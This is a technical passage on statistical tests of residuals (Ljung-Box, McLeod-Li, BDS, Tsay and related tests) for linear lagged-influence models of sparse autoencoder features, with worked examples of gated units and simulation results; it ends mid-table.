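### Autocorrelation in one unit's residuals

For a single unit, the residual autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

$$\hat\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} r_t\, r_{t-k}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2}.$$

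When the series consists of many separate texts, the sum in the numerator should only include pairs from the same text. The Ljung-Box statistic combines the first $m$ autocorrelations:

$$Q_m = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{T-k}.$$

If no autocorrelation remains, $Q_m$ for a single series fitted to its own last $p$ values has approximately a chi-square distribution with $m - p$ degrees of freedom. We subtract $p$ because the fit has already removed some of the correlation. With $p = 2$ and $m = 10$, we reject the model at the 5% level if $Q_m$ is above 15.5. For one equation of a larger model, $m - p$ is a rough guide, since the other units' lags also remove some correlation.

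If a test rejects the hypothesis that the residuals are uncorrelated, the first explanations to consider are that the model has too few lags or omits a unit that depends on its own past. Suppose $y_t = h_{t-1} + e_t$, where $h$ is an unrecorded unit with variance 1 and autocorrelation 0.9, and $e_t$ is standard normal noise. If we regress $y_t$ on $y_{t-1}$, the residuals have autocorrelation −0.11 at lag 1 and 0.15 at lag 2. Adding more lags would reduce these correlations, but the model would still omit $h$.

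A gate can also cause autocorrelation in the residuals. If the on/off gate and its source both have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the residuals from a regression on both have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.16. Adding the past of the target $y$ to the regression removes much of this, but it also gives $y$ a coefficient of about 0.16 on its own past, even though $y$ does not directly depend on its past. So a researcher who adds lags until the test passes may be adding false edges.

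### The joint test across units

Testing each unit's residuals against their own past misses correlation between units. Let $y_t = x_{t-2} + e_t$, with $x$ and $e$ again independent standard normal, and fit a model with one lag. The residual of $y$ is then $y$ itself, which has no autocorrelation, so it passes the Ljung-Box test. But this residual has a correlation of 0.71 with the residual of $x$ two steps earlier.

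Hosking's multivariate statistic includes such correlations. It uses the residual covariance matrices $\hat\Gamma_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} r_t r_{t-k}^\top$:

$$H_m = T^2 \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{T-k}\, \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\hat\Gamma_k^\top \hat\Gamma_0^{-1} \hat\Gamma_k \hat\Gamma_0^{-1}\right).$$

The usual reference distribution is chi-square with $n^2(m-p)$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of units. A variant by Li and McLeod corrects for small samples differently. The two seem to work about equally well in simulations, according to *Improved multivariate portmanteau test* (2016).

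*Center-outward Rank- and Sign-based VARMA Portmanteau Tests* (Hallin and Liu, 2022) shows that the chi-square distribution routinely used for these tests is not the exact limit for any fixed $m$, even with normal noise, and that the approximation needs both $m$ and $T$ to be large. *Corrected portmanteau tests for VAR models with time-varying variance* (2011) finds that when the noise variance changes over time, the true limit can be very different from chi-square, however large $m$ is. A rejection may therefore reflect changing variance rather than missing lags.

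Simulation avoids some of these problems. Mahdi (2020) describes *portes*, an R package that generates new series from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and recalculates the test statistic. If $b$ of $N$ simulated values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$. This method doesn't require counting degrees of freedom, which helps with a lasso fit, where it is unclear how many to subtract. However, the simulated noise must resemble the real residuals, and the package uses normal noise by default.

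An example in the package's documentation shows that the test result can depend on $m$. For a set of four Canadian economic series, different standard selection criteria selected one, two or three lags. With one lag, a multivariate Box-Pierce test, which is closely related to Hosking's, rejected the model at low values of $m$ but not at 12 or 16. Another joint test, based on the determinant of the residual correlation matrix, rejected the one-lag model at every $m$ tried and did not reject the three-lag model. A researcher should therefore report results for several values of $m$, including small ones.

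The joint test is impractical for thousands of features. Each additional lag adds $3{,}072^2$, or about 9.4 million, degrees of freedom, and a few real correlations would go undetected among millions of chance ones. The researcher can instead apply the test to small groups of units around the edges of interest.

### Why one lag length may not suit all features

The fixed-lag model uses the same $p$ for every unit. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason to doubt that any single choice suits a language model. It trains an autoencoder in which each feature $j$ has a state $s_j$ that carries over from token to token:

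$$s_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, s_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}.$$

Here $a_{j,t}$ is the feature's activation at the current token, and the training procedure learns a separate persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ for each feature, capped at 0.999. The state is a weighted sum of all past activations. Activations from twenty or more tokens ago have about a millionth of the total weight when $\lambda_j = 0.5$ and 98% when $\lambda_j = 0.999$.

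The learned coefficients vary widely. In both Gemma-2-2B and a version of Pythia that Song and colleagues studied, most features are fast and a small group is very slow. When groups of features had to share one coefficient, the range of timescales narrowed, which suggests that the differences between features are real.

The slow features also hold information over distances that a twenty-lag model cannot cover. In one experiment, the researchers trained a linear classifier at the end of a passage to detect whether it contained a malicious instruction to an AI agent, then applied the classifier to tokens up to 350 positions later. Its accuracy fell toward chance with fast features, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

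This evidence is indirect, because each feature in the autoencoder carries forward only its own past, so the autoencoder does not estimate lagged influence between features. Slow decay alone also doesn't require many lags. If the researcher records the state $s_j$, one lag with coefficient $\lambda_j$ reproduces its memory exactly. But ordinary autoencoder features are closer to $a_j$ than to $s_j$. If a target responds to another feature's accumulated state, a model of the activations needs lags that reach as far back as that state does.

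Residual autocorrelation should therefore be examined separately for each feature, with a larger $m$ for the slow ones. Because most features are fast, an overall average or selection criterion would mostly reflect them, and a value of $p$ could look adequate while the slow features' residuals were still strongly autocorrelated.

### Squared residuals

Residuals can be uncorrelated and still have a predictable size. The McLeod-Li test looks for this by applying the Ljung-Box formula to the autocorrelations $\hat\rho_k^{(2)}$ of the squared residuals, measured from their mean:

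$$Q_m^{(2)} = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\big(\hat\rho_k^{(2)}\big)^2}{T-k}.$$

*Diagnostic Checking ARMA Time Series Models Using Squared-Residual Autocorrelations* (McLeod and Li, 1983) showed that the autocorrelations of the squared residuals, multiplied by $\sqrt{T}$, behave like independent standard normal variables in large samples. The statistic therefore has $m$ degrees of freedom, with no deduction for the fitted coefficients.

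Robert Engle's 1982 test reaches nearly the same result by regression. It tests for autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity (ARCH), in which the noise variance depends on recent squared errors. As SHAZAM's *Testing for ARCH* describes, the researcher regresses $r_t^2$ on a constant and its own last $q$ values, then multiplies the $R^2$ by $T - q$. If the variance is constant, the product approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom.

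Tests for changing variance should come after the model includes enough lags to remove autocorrelation from the residuals. If normally distributed residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.5, their squares have an autocorrelation of 0.25, even when their variance is constant. A missing lag can therefore be mistaken for changing variance.

When the residuals are uncorrelated but their squares are correlated, either the variance of the noise is changing or an effect is. If only the variance changes, least squares still converges to the right coefficients, but the usual standard errors can be wrong, so some edges in the graph may wrongly pass a significance test. If an effect changes, the estimated coefficient is only an average of that effect's different values.

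The on/off gate passes all of these tests. Because $g - 0.5$ is always +0.5 or −0.5 and $x$ is symmetric around zero, the term $(g_{t-1}-0.5)\,x_{t-1}$ is normally distributed and independent from step to step. The target's residuals are therefore exactly independent normal values with variance 1.25, so neither they nor their squares are autocorrelated. No test that uses only these residuals can detect the gate, regardless of the amount of data.

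An autocorrelated source helps the test only a little. Suppose $x$ has autocorrelation 0.9 and the gate is still redrawn at each step. Large values of $x$ come in runs, and so do large residuals. The squared residuals have covariance $0.25^2 \times 2 \times 0.9^2 = 0.101$ at lag one and variance $2 \times 1.25^2 = 3.125$, so their correlation is only 0.03. With 1,000 steps, this adds about 1 to a one-lag statistic whose 5% threshold is 3.84.

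### Comparing powers of residuals and lagged units

Correlations between different powers can reveal other kinds of dependence. Psaradakis and Vávra (2016), in *Portmanteau Tests for Linearity of Stationary Time Series*, correlate earlier residuals raised to the power $a$ with later residuals raised to the power $b$, and combine the results over $m$ lags:

$$Q_m^{(a,b)} = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\hat\rho_{ab}(k)^2}{T-k}, \qquad \hat\rho_{ab}(k) = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{t-k}^{\,a},\, r_t^{\,b}\big).$$

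For $a + b > 2$ they derive a chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, again with none deducted. If the residuals are skewed, the fit can affect the correlation between a residual and earlier squared residuals. *New Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Time Series Models* (Mahdi, 2020) includes a correction for this. This correction may matter for autoencoder features, which are often skewed.

Psaradakis and Vávra ran the tests on simulated series from thirteen nonlinear processes. With series of 500 steps, the test of earlier residuals against later squared residuals rejected linearity in 77% of cases on average. The test of squares against squares rejected it in 72%, and the test of earlier squares against later residuals in 40%. For eleven of the thirteen processes, at least one of the two tests that pair residuals with squares rejected linearity more often than the McLeod-Li test.

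These are still comparisons within one residual series, so they cannot detect the on/off gate either. The comparison that works is between the squared residual and the squared source. From the residual formula,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_t^2, x_{t-1}^2) = 0.25\,\mathrm{Var}(x_{t-1}^2) = 0.5 ,$$

and dividing by the standard deviations $\sqrt{3.125}$ and $\sqrt{2}$ gives a correlation of 0.2. This is the bow tie from the plot expressed as a number.

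To test the correlation, the researcher multiplies its square by $T$ and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. With 1,000 steps, the gate adds about 40 to this statistic, far above the threshold of 3.84. To test every source at once, the researcher regresses $r_t^2$ on a constant and the squares of all $np$ lagged values, each measured from its mean. If the noise is independent of the past, $T$ times the $R^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $np$ degrees of freedom. Fitting the original model does not reduce the degrees of freedom, because small errors in its coefficients have almost no effect on these correlations.

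| Population correlation | On/off gate | On/off gate, source autocorrelation 0.9 | Sign-flip gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual with previous residual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared residual with previous squared residual | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Squared residual with squared lagged source | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

(The gate is redrawn at each step in all three cases.)

The sign-flip gate gives the clearest result, even though the fitted graph has no edge from $x$ to $y$. The test should therefore cover pairs of units without an edge as well as pairs with one.

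Using the source's residual instead of its recorded value weakens the test when the source $x$ is predictable from its past. A joint test on the residuals of all units and their squares, such as the one in Jasiak and Manafi Neyazi (2025), *GCov-Based Portmanteau Test*, compares, among other things, $y$'s squared residual with $x$'s earlier squared residual. When $x$ is unpredictable, its residual is $x$ itself and the correlation is still 0.2. When $x$ has autocorrelation 0.9, its residual contains only the part of each value that past values don't predict, and the correlation falls to 0.04.

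Correlating the squared residual with the squared source also distinguishes the two processes that gave identical coefficients in the previous section. When $y$ copies $x$ from a random lag of 1 to 20 steps, the correlation is 0.024 at each of the twenty lags. When $y$ is a constant weighted sum of the same twenty values, it is zero at every lag. Over 1,000 steps, these small correlations add about 12 to a test statistic that averages 20 under the correct model and has a 5% threshold of 31.4. Over 10,000 steps, they add about 119.

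A positive result can also occur when the effect is constant. Suppose $x$ has a constant effect of 0.5 on $y$ and also makes $y$ noisier, with noise variance $1 + 0.25\,x_{t-1}^2$. The variance then depends on $x$ exactly as it does with the on/off gate, and the correlation is 0.19, but the coefficient of 0.5 in the graph is correct at every step. If the researcher has recorded the gate, they can distinguish the two explanations with a regression that includes the product $g_{t-1}x_{t-1}$.

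## The BDS test for any remaining dependence

The tests in the previous section compare particular powers of the residuals, so they can miss other kinds of dependence. In 1987 the economists Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman proposed a more general test, now called BDS after their initials. Its null hypothesis is that the residuals are independent and identically distributed (iid). The test counts how often short patterns in the series recur and compares the count with the one expected under that hypothesis.

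### Counting similar histories

A history is a run of $m$ successive residuals from one unit, $(r_t, \dots, r_{t+m-1})$. Two histories are close if each residual in one is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding residual in the other. The correlation integral $C_m$ is the share of all pairs of histories that are close. With $N = T - m + 1$ histories,

$$C_m = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{s<t}\; \prod_{k=0}^{m-1} I\big(|r_{s+k} - r_{t+k}| \le \varepsilon\big),$$

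where $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $C_1$ is the share of single residuals that are close. If the residuals are iid, closeness at one step tells us nothing about the next, so $C_m$ should equal $C_1^m$ apart from sampling error. For example, if half of all pairs of single residuals are close, a quarter of all pairs of two-step histories should be.

With $m = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the six residuals −0.9, −0.7, −0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 form five histories and therefore ten pairs. We compute $C_1$ from the first five residuals only, so that it also uses ten pairs. The three negative values are close to each other, as are the two positive ones, so four of the ten pairs are close and $C_1 = 0.4$. The histories are (−0.9, −0.7), (−0.7, −0.8), (−0.8, 0.8), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.7). The first two are close to each other, as are the last two, which makes two close pairs and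 $C_2 = 0.2$. This is more than $C_1^2 = 0.16$ because the series stays low for three steps and then stays high.

The BDS statistic divides the difference by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis:

$$W_m = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{C_m - C_1^m}{\sigma_m}, \qquad \sigma_m^2 = 4\,(K - C_1^2)^2 \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} j^2 K^{m-1-j} C_1^{2(j-1)} .$$

$K$ is the probability that two residuals are both within $\varepsilon$ of a third. *The BDS test of independence* (Baum, Hurn and Lindsay, 2021) gives this short form of the variance. For long series $W_m$ is approximately standard normal, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when $|W_m| > 1.96$.

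In the variance formula, Baum and colleagues also count each residual as close to itself. This changes $C_1$ to $13/25 = 0.52$ and gives $K = 35/125 = 0.28$. So $\sigma_2 = 2(0.28 - 0.2704) = 0.0192$, and $W_2 = \sqrt5 \times 0.04/0.0192 = 4.7$. The normal approximation is useless for five histories, so the apparent high significance of this value can't be trusted.

### Choosing the history length and the distance

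Researchers usually try $m$ from 2 to 5 and $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations of the residuals. Brooks and Heravi (1999), in *The effect of (mis-specified) GARCH filters on the finite sample distribution*, repeat this advice for series of about 500 steps and complain that many researchers ignore it. If $\varepsilon$ is too small or $m$ too large, hardly any histories are close. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, almost all of them are, so the count contains little information.

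The choice of distance can decide the result of the BDS test. Baum and colleagues fitted a threshold model, whose coefficients switch when an earlier value crosses a limit, to 315 years of sunspot numbers. The residuals looked patternless in a plot. With $m=2$, the BDS statistic was 6.1 at a distance of half a standard deviation, 4.3 at one, 2.2 at two and 0.5 at two and a half.

The statistics program EViews instead chooses $\varepsilon$ so that a set share of pairs is close, by default 70%. EViews' *BDS Independence Test* explains that this method depends least on the shape of the distribution. The method may still work badly for sparse autoencoder features, which are exactly zero at most tokens. If a feature is active at 1% of tokens, it is inactive at both tokens in 98% of pairs, and the residuals in those pairs differ only because the linear model's predictions differ. With an $\varepsilon$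 that makes 70% of pairs close, the test would mostly compare predictions with each other.

### Why the test works on residuals of a linear model

The theory above assumes that we observe the true errors, but residuals also include estimation error from the fitted coefficients. *A test for independence based on the correlation dimension* (Broock, Scheinkman and colleagues, 1996) showed that this estimation error does not change the statistic's limiting distribution in models with additive iid noise.

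An error in a coefficient slightly shifts each residual, and therefore the difference between two residuals. If the difference increases, pairs whose difference was just below $\varepsilon$ stop being close, while pairs whose difference was just below $-\varepsilon$ become close. The difference between two iid values is distributed symmetrically around zero, so about as many pairs become close as stop being close. The error therefore has no first-order effect on $C_m$ or $C_1^m$.

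This argument requires some conditions. In *The BDS Test as a Test for the Adequacy of a GARCH(1,1)*, Caporale, Ntantamis and colleagues review a set from the econometrician Pedro de Lima. Among other things, the series' dependence on its past must fade quickly enough, the estimated coefficients must converge to the true ones, and the noise must have a bounded density. A feature with many exact zeros is unlikely to meet the last condition.

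The cancellation fails for GARCH, the standard model of changing variance. GARCH predicts the variance at each step from the previous squared residual and the previous variance. The researcher then divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation and tests the result. An error in the predicted variance multiplies the residual instead of shifting it. Multiplying by a factor above 1 pushes differences near $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ outward, so pairs leave the interval at both edges and none enter. Since the factor varies with the recent past, the effects on $C_m$ and $C_1^m$ don't cancel either.

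Brooks and Heravi measured the distortion with 5,000 simulated GARCH series of 500 steps each. At $m = 2$ and one standard deviation, the upper 2.5% point of the statistic was 1.48 instead of 1.96, so the test rejects too rarely at the usual threshold. At $m = 10$ and half a standard deviation, the upper 0.5% point was 48.4 instead of 2.58. Taking the logarithm of the squared standardised residual corrects this by turning the multiplied error into an added one. In simulations by Caporale and colleagues, the test then rejected correct models at close to the intended rate, even for some processes that violated most of de Lima's conditions.

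A variance model can also hide a fault in the linear model. Brooks and Heravi simulated a bilinear process, in which the previous value is multiplied by the previous noise, much as a gate multiplies a signal. BDS rejected the raw series every time at $m = 2$ and one standard deviation. After they fitted a GARCH model, which is wrong for this process, BDS rejected only 23% of the time at the 5% level. So if a researcher fits a variance model to a network's residuals and BDS then passes, the coefficients of the linear model may still vary.

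### Size and power in simulations

Bisaglia and Gerolimetto (2014), in *Testing for (non)linearity in economic time series*, simulated 2,000 series for each of several processes and four lengths. The table gives the percentage that BDS rejected at the 5% level, with $m=2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Process | 100 steps | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 13.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
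| Noise variance rises with the last squared value | 52.6 | 85.5 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Coefficient switches at random between −0.5 and 0.4 | 41.8 | 73.2 | 95.6 | 100 |
| Coefficient switches between −0.5 and 0.4 at a threshold | 41.7 | 69.9 | 91.6 | 99.6 |
| Coefficient and constant both switch at a threshold | 15.4 | 15.0 | 18.9 | 22.6 |

The first row shows the false alarm rate, which is far too high at 100 steps and near the intended 5% from 500 steps on. Bisaglia and Gerolimetto conclude that BDS should be run first because it has high power, followed by other tests that can identify the kind of nonlinearity.

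The last row shows the risk of stopping after a series passes BDS. With $m = 2$, BDS missed the changing coefficient in most series even at 1,000 steps, while Tsay's test, which checks for products of past values, rejected every series of 250 steps or more. Raising $m$ to 3 increased BDS's rejection rate at 1,000 steps from 22.6% to 83.1%, but a researcher with real data wouldn't know in advance which $m$ to use.

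Power also depends on how strong the dependence is. For GARCH series of 500 steps, Bisaglia and Gerolimetto found a rejection rate of 86%. Ashley and Patterson (2010), in *A Test of the GARCH(1, 1) Specification for Daily Stock Returns*, found only 48% with the same $m$, $\varepsilon$ and length. They estimated their GARCH model from stock returns, and its variance responded about half as strongly to the previous squared value as the variance in Bisaglia and Gerolimetto's model did.

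### What a rejection means

A rejection means that the residuals are dependent, that their distribution changes along the series, or both. Ashley and Patterson point out that the test cannot distinguish between the two.

Missing lags alone can cause BDS to reject. When Brooks and Heravi applied BDS directly to a series of 500 steps with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, it rejected every time at $m = 2$ and one standard deviation. The researcher should therefore remove autocorrelation first, as Altuğ, Ashley and Patterson (1998) did in *Are Technology Shocks Nonlinear?* before testing American economic series. They also replaced the normal thresholds with ones from resampled data, since the normal approximation for BDS holds only in very long series.

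The test also rejects when the average residual drifts, as in the hand count, or when the size of the noise changes. Suppose the coefficients are constant, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in prose and 2 in code. If the series has 500 steps of each, grouped in long runs, the BDS statistic at $m=2$ with a distance threshold of one standard deviation averages about 5. The test rejects even though every edge in the influence graph may be correct.

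For sparse features, a rejection is even weaker evidence. If a feature cannot go below zero, its residual cannot go below minus the prediction. The residual's distribution therefore varies with the prediction, so the residuals depend on the past even if the linear prediction is right on average. With enough tokens, BDS will probably reject the model for most such features. The test is most useful for neurons or features with roughly continuous values, and a pass is often more informative than a rejection.

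### The worked example

In the worked example with an unpredictable source $x$, the residuals of the target $y$ are iid with either type of gate. The BDS test on these residuals alone therefore rejects no more often than it would for a correct model.

This differs from the simulation in which a coefficient switched at random and BDS rejected 95.6% of series of 500 steps. There, the coefficient multiplied the unit's own past, so a large value made the next residual large as well, and the effect was visible within one series. In the worked example, the gate multiplies another unit's past, whose size can't be recovered from the residuals of $y$.

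If the source has autocorrelation 0.9, the residuals of $y$ become slightly dependent. For the on/off gate, redrawn at each step, the BDS statistic at $m = 2$ and a distance threshold of one standard deviation averages about 0.9 with 1,000 steps and 2.9 with 10,000. In principle, the test can therefore detect the gate, but only in a long series.

### Testing several series together

BDS extends to several units if we replace each residual with the vector of all units' residuals at that step. Two vectors are close when they differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each coordinate. If the vectors are iid, $C_m$ should again equal $C_1^m$. In the worked example, the vector contains the residual of $y$ and the residual of $x$, which is $x$ itself. A two-step history contains $x_t$ and the next residual of $y$, whose size depends on $x_t$, so the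 test can detect the gate.

The vector version loses power quickly as the number of units grows. With twenty independent, normally distributed units and an $\varepsilon$ of one standard deviation, about two pairs of vectors in a million are close. A series of 1,000 steps would contain about one such pair. A larger $\varepsilon$ produces more close pairs, but each coordinate then contributes less information, so the vector test is practical only for small groups of units.

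A more direct approach is to test whether the residual $r_t$ is independent of one past regressor, such as $x_{t-1}$. Let $C_{rx}$ be the share of pairs of steps $s$ and $t$ for which $r_s$ is close to $r_t$ and $x_{s-1}$ is also close to $x_{t-1}$. If the two series are independent of each other and over time, $C_{rx}$ should equal the product of the separate shares, $C_r C_x$. The standardised difference is

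$$V = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{C_{rx} - C_r C_x}{2\sqrt{(K_r - C_r^2)(K_x - C_x^2)}} ,$$

which is again approximately standard normal for large $N$, here the number of steps compared. Because the shifts cancel here too, estimating the linear coefficients doesn't change this approximation. With 1,000 steps, $m=2$ for the BDS tests and an $\varepsilon$ of one standard deviation throughout, the statistics average:

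| Test | On/off gate | Sign-flip gate |
|---|---|---|
| BDS on the residuals of $y$ | 0 | 0 |
| BDS on the residuals of $x$ and $y$ together | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Residual of $y$ against the previous $x$ | 6.1 | 18.7 |

The direct test is stronger because the vector test also requires closeness in the earlier residual of $y$ and the later value of $x$, which are unrelated to the gate. For the on/off gate, the direct test is about as strong as correlating the squared residual with the squared source, which gives about 6.3 on the same scale, but it doesn't require the researcher to guess that squares are the right thing to compare.

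Distance covariance also avoids choosing $\varepsilon$, because it uses the distances $|r_s - r_t|$ and $|x_{s-1} - x_{t-1}|$ themselves. The researcher puts each set of distances in a matrix, subtracts the row and column means, adds back the overall mean, and averages the products of matching entries. In the population, the result is zero only if the two variables are independent, provided that both have finite means. To judge an estimate, the researcher compares it with values recomputed after breaking the alignment between the two series.

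Like the correlation between squares, all of these tests also react when $x$ changes only the size of the noise.

### The cost of comparing all pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. Song and colleagues recorded 50 million tokens, which would give about $1.25 \times 10^{15}$ pairs for a single feature. Baum and colleagues say their program, which compares every pair, is unsuitable for large simulation studies. The version in the Python library statsmodels builds matrices with a row and a column for every step. At 50 million tokens, one matrix would take 2.5 petabytes even at one byte per entry.

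The researcher therefore has to use a sample, which must consist of unbroken stretches of text because a history is made up of successive tokens. For example, 100 stretches of 2,000 tokens give about 2 million pairs each, or 200 million in total. If the stretches are independent, the sum of their 100 statistics divided by 10 is again approximately standard normal. This combined statistic has about the same power to detect dependence within stretches as one BDS test on all 200,000 tokens, but uses a hundredth of the pairs. It would be about 13 for the on/off gate with an autocorrelated source.

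Each statistic compares only tokens from the same stretch, so differences in noise between texts do not cause a rejection, as they could if all the texts were joined into one series. But a small bias in the individual statistics accumulates when they are combined. If each one is too high by 0.2 on average, the combined statistic is too high by 2, which is enough to reject a correct model.

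## Tsay's test and other tests for missing products and thresholds

Each test in this section checks whether adding certain terms to the linear model would improve its predictions. A rejection therefore suggests how to repair the model, whereas a BDS rejection gives little guidance. When one unit gates another, the missing term is the product of their past values. The statistician Ruey Tsay published a test for such products in 1986.

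### Tsay's test step by step

Tsay's original test used one series and its own lags. Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, point out that the predictors can include other variables too, which activation series require. Suppose the model for a target $y_t$ has a constant and $K$ lagged values, where $K = np$ for $n$ units and $p$ lags. These values have $q = K(K+1)/2$ different products, counting squares. (Bisaglia and Gerolimetto print $p(p-1)/2$ for a single series, which seems to be a misprint.) The test has four steps:

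1. Regress $y_t$ on the constant and the $K$ lagged values, and keep the residuals $r_t$.
2. Regress each of the $q$ products on the same constant and lagged values, and collect these residuals in a vector $v_t$.
3. Regress $r_t$ on $v_t$. Let $S_0$ be the sum of the squared $r_t$, and $S_1$ the sum of squares that remains after this regression.
4. Compute

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/q}{S_1/(T-K-q-1)} .$$

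$T$ is the number of steps used in the regressions. If the linear model is right and the noise has constant variance, then for long series $F$ approximately follows an F distribution with $q$ and $T-K-q-1$ degrees of freedom.

Step 2 removes the part of each product that the linear model can already fit. For example, if a unit's values are all positive, its square rises with the unit, and only the curved remainder adds information. The researcher can also skip the separate regressions and add all the products to the linear model, which gives the same $F$, as Castle and Hendry (2010) note in *A Low-Dimension Portmanteau Test for Non-linearity*.

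### Why a gate is a missing product

In the worked example with the on/off gate, the linear fit gives $x$ a slope of 0.5 and leaves the residual

$$r_t = (g_{t-1} - 0.5)\,x_{t-1} + e_t .$$

Step 2 regresses the product $g_{t-1}x_{t-1}$ on a constant, $x_{t-1}$ and $g_{t-1}$. The slope on $x_{t-1}$ is again 0.5, and the remainder is $(g_{t-1}-0.5)\,x_{t-1}$, the same term that appears in $r_t$. The slope on this remainder in step 3 is therefore 1, which leaves only the noise $e_t$.

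Over 400 steps, $S_0$ is about 500 and $S_1$ about 400. Testing this product alone gives an $F$ of about 100, compared with a 5% threshold of 3.9. A researcher who doesn't know which product matters would include all the squares and pairwise products of the previous $x$, $g$ and $y$, except $g^2$, which equals $g$ when the gate is 0 or 1. With these five products, $F$ averages about 21, still far above its threshold of 2.2.

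Gates in trained networks usually take intermediate values. An LSTM gate is the logistic function of a weighted sum $s$, and for small $s$ we have $\sigma(s) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{4}$. The gated signal is therefore

$$\sigma(s)\,x \approx \tfrac12\,x + \tfrac14\,s\,x ,$$

and the linear model can only match the first term. Because $s$ is a weighted sum, the missing term is spread over the products of $x$ with every unit that feeds the gate. An LSTM gate also depends on the current input, so the products should include it along with the lagged values.

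### Keenan's test, RESET and unrecorded gates

An earlier test, published by Keenan in 1985, adds only one term, the square of the model's own prediction $\hat y_t$. It suits cases where the target depends on a curved function of the same weighted sum that the linear model uses. A gate is not such a case. In the worked example, $\hat y_t$ is close to $0.5\,x_{t-1}$, so its square is proportional to $x_{t-1}^2$, and

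$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_t, x_{t-1}^2) = E[g_{t-1}-0.5]\;E[x_{t-1}^3] = 0 .$$

Keenan's test therefore fails to detect the gate even when the researcher has recorded it. In practice the test still rejects roughly 30% of the time at the nominal 5% level, for two reasons. The estimated slope of the gate is never exactly zero, so the squared prediction contains a small $g x$ term. The residuals are also larger when $x$ is far from zero, while the F distribution requires constant variance. A longer series would not raise the rejection rate.

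Ramsey's 1969 RESET (regression equation specification error test) also adds higher powers of the prediction. These don't help either, because the gate is equally likely to be open or closed whatever the value of $x_{t-1}$. The average residual is therefore zero at every value of $x_{t-1}$, so no power or other function of $x_{t-1}$ can predict the residual.

If the gate is missing from the data, the researcher can form only products of $x$ and $y$, and by the same argument none of them predicts the residual. The table gives the average result for each choice over 400 steps.

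| Terms added to the linear model | Degrees of freedom | Average $F$ | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate times source | 1 | 101 | 3.9 |
| All five products of $x$, $g$ and $y$ | 5 | 21 | 2.2 |
| Squared prediction (Keenan) | 1 | 4 | 3.9 |
| Squared source, gate not recorded | 1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

A correct model would average about 1 in each row. The 1.8 in the last row comes entirely from the uneven size of the residuals and corresponds to a rejection rate of about 14%.

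### Neural-network tests

A researcher can also add flexible functions of all the predictors. The econometrician Halbert White proposed this in 1989, using hidden units of the form $\sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma^\top \ell_t)$, where $\ell_t$ contains the $K$ lagged values and the weights $\gamma$ are random. Lee and colleagues rescaled their variables to lie between 0 and 1 and drew ten hidden units with weights between −2 and 2. They reduced these units to two or three principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums ordered by variance, then regressed the residuals on the components and the original predictors. The test statistic is $T$ times the $R^2$ of this regression, and it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per component.

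A hidden unit that receives both $x$ and $g$ responds differently to $x$ when the gate is open, so it can pick up part of the missing product. How much depends on the random weights. Lee and colleagues applied the test five times to monthly changes in the US Treasury bill rate, with new weights each time, and the p-values ranged from 0.001 to 0.243. They recommend drawing the weights several times and correcting for multiple testing.

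Teräsvirta, Lin and Granger removed the randomness in 1993 by replacing the hidden units with a polynomial approximation, so the added terms are all products of two or three lagged values. The three-way products can detect effects that Tsay's test misses. For example, the earlier gate that opens only when $|x| > 1$ has positive output for large positive $x$ and negative output for large negative $x$, so $x^2$ is uncorrelated with the residual. Adding $x^3$ instead gives an $F$ of about 15 over 400 steps.

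Three-way products can even reveal an unrecorded gate if the gate changes slowly. If the previous target had the same sign as the source before it, the gate was probably open and is probably still open. The product $x_{t-1}\,x_{t-2}\,y_{t-1}$ captures this. For an on/off gate with autocorrelation 0.9, this term alone gives an $F$ of about 9 over 400 steps, but it does not help detect a gate that is redrawn at each step.

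### Power in simulations

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with each test's cutoff set so that it rejected linearity in about 5% of linear series. The table shows the percentage of 200-step series in which each test rejected linearity.

| Process | Tsay | RESET | White's neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 0.9 if the last value is between −1 and 1, otherwise −0.3 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 79.8 |
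| Sign of the last value, plus noise | 15.0 | 32.7 | 98.9 |
| Two lags, plus the last value times the last noise term | 98.8 | 77.3 | 94.2 |
| Square of another series, with noise variance about 50 times larger | 42 | 17 | 30 |

Tsay's test did badly on the first two processes because, with one lag, the only product is the square of the last value, and both processes treat positive and negative values symmetrically. The test did best on the last two, where the missing term is a product or a square. Lee and colleagues conclude that no test dominates the others.

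Bisaglia and Gerolimetto provide the closest comparison between recorded and unrecorded gates. Two processes in the BDS table have a coefficient that switches between −0.5 and 0.4. In one, it switches when the last value, which the researcher has recorded, crosses a threshold; in the other, it switches at random. The table gives rejection percentages at the 5% level, with two lags for the first three tests.

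| Test | Threshold, 100 steps | Threshold, 500 steps | Hidden switch, 100 steps | Hidden switch, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
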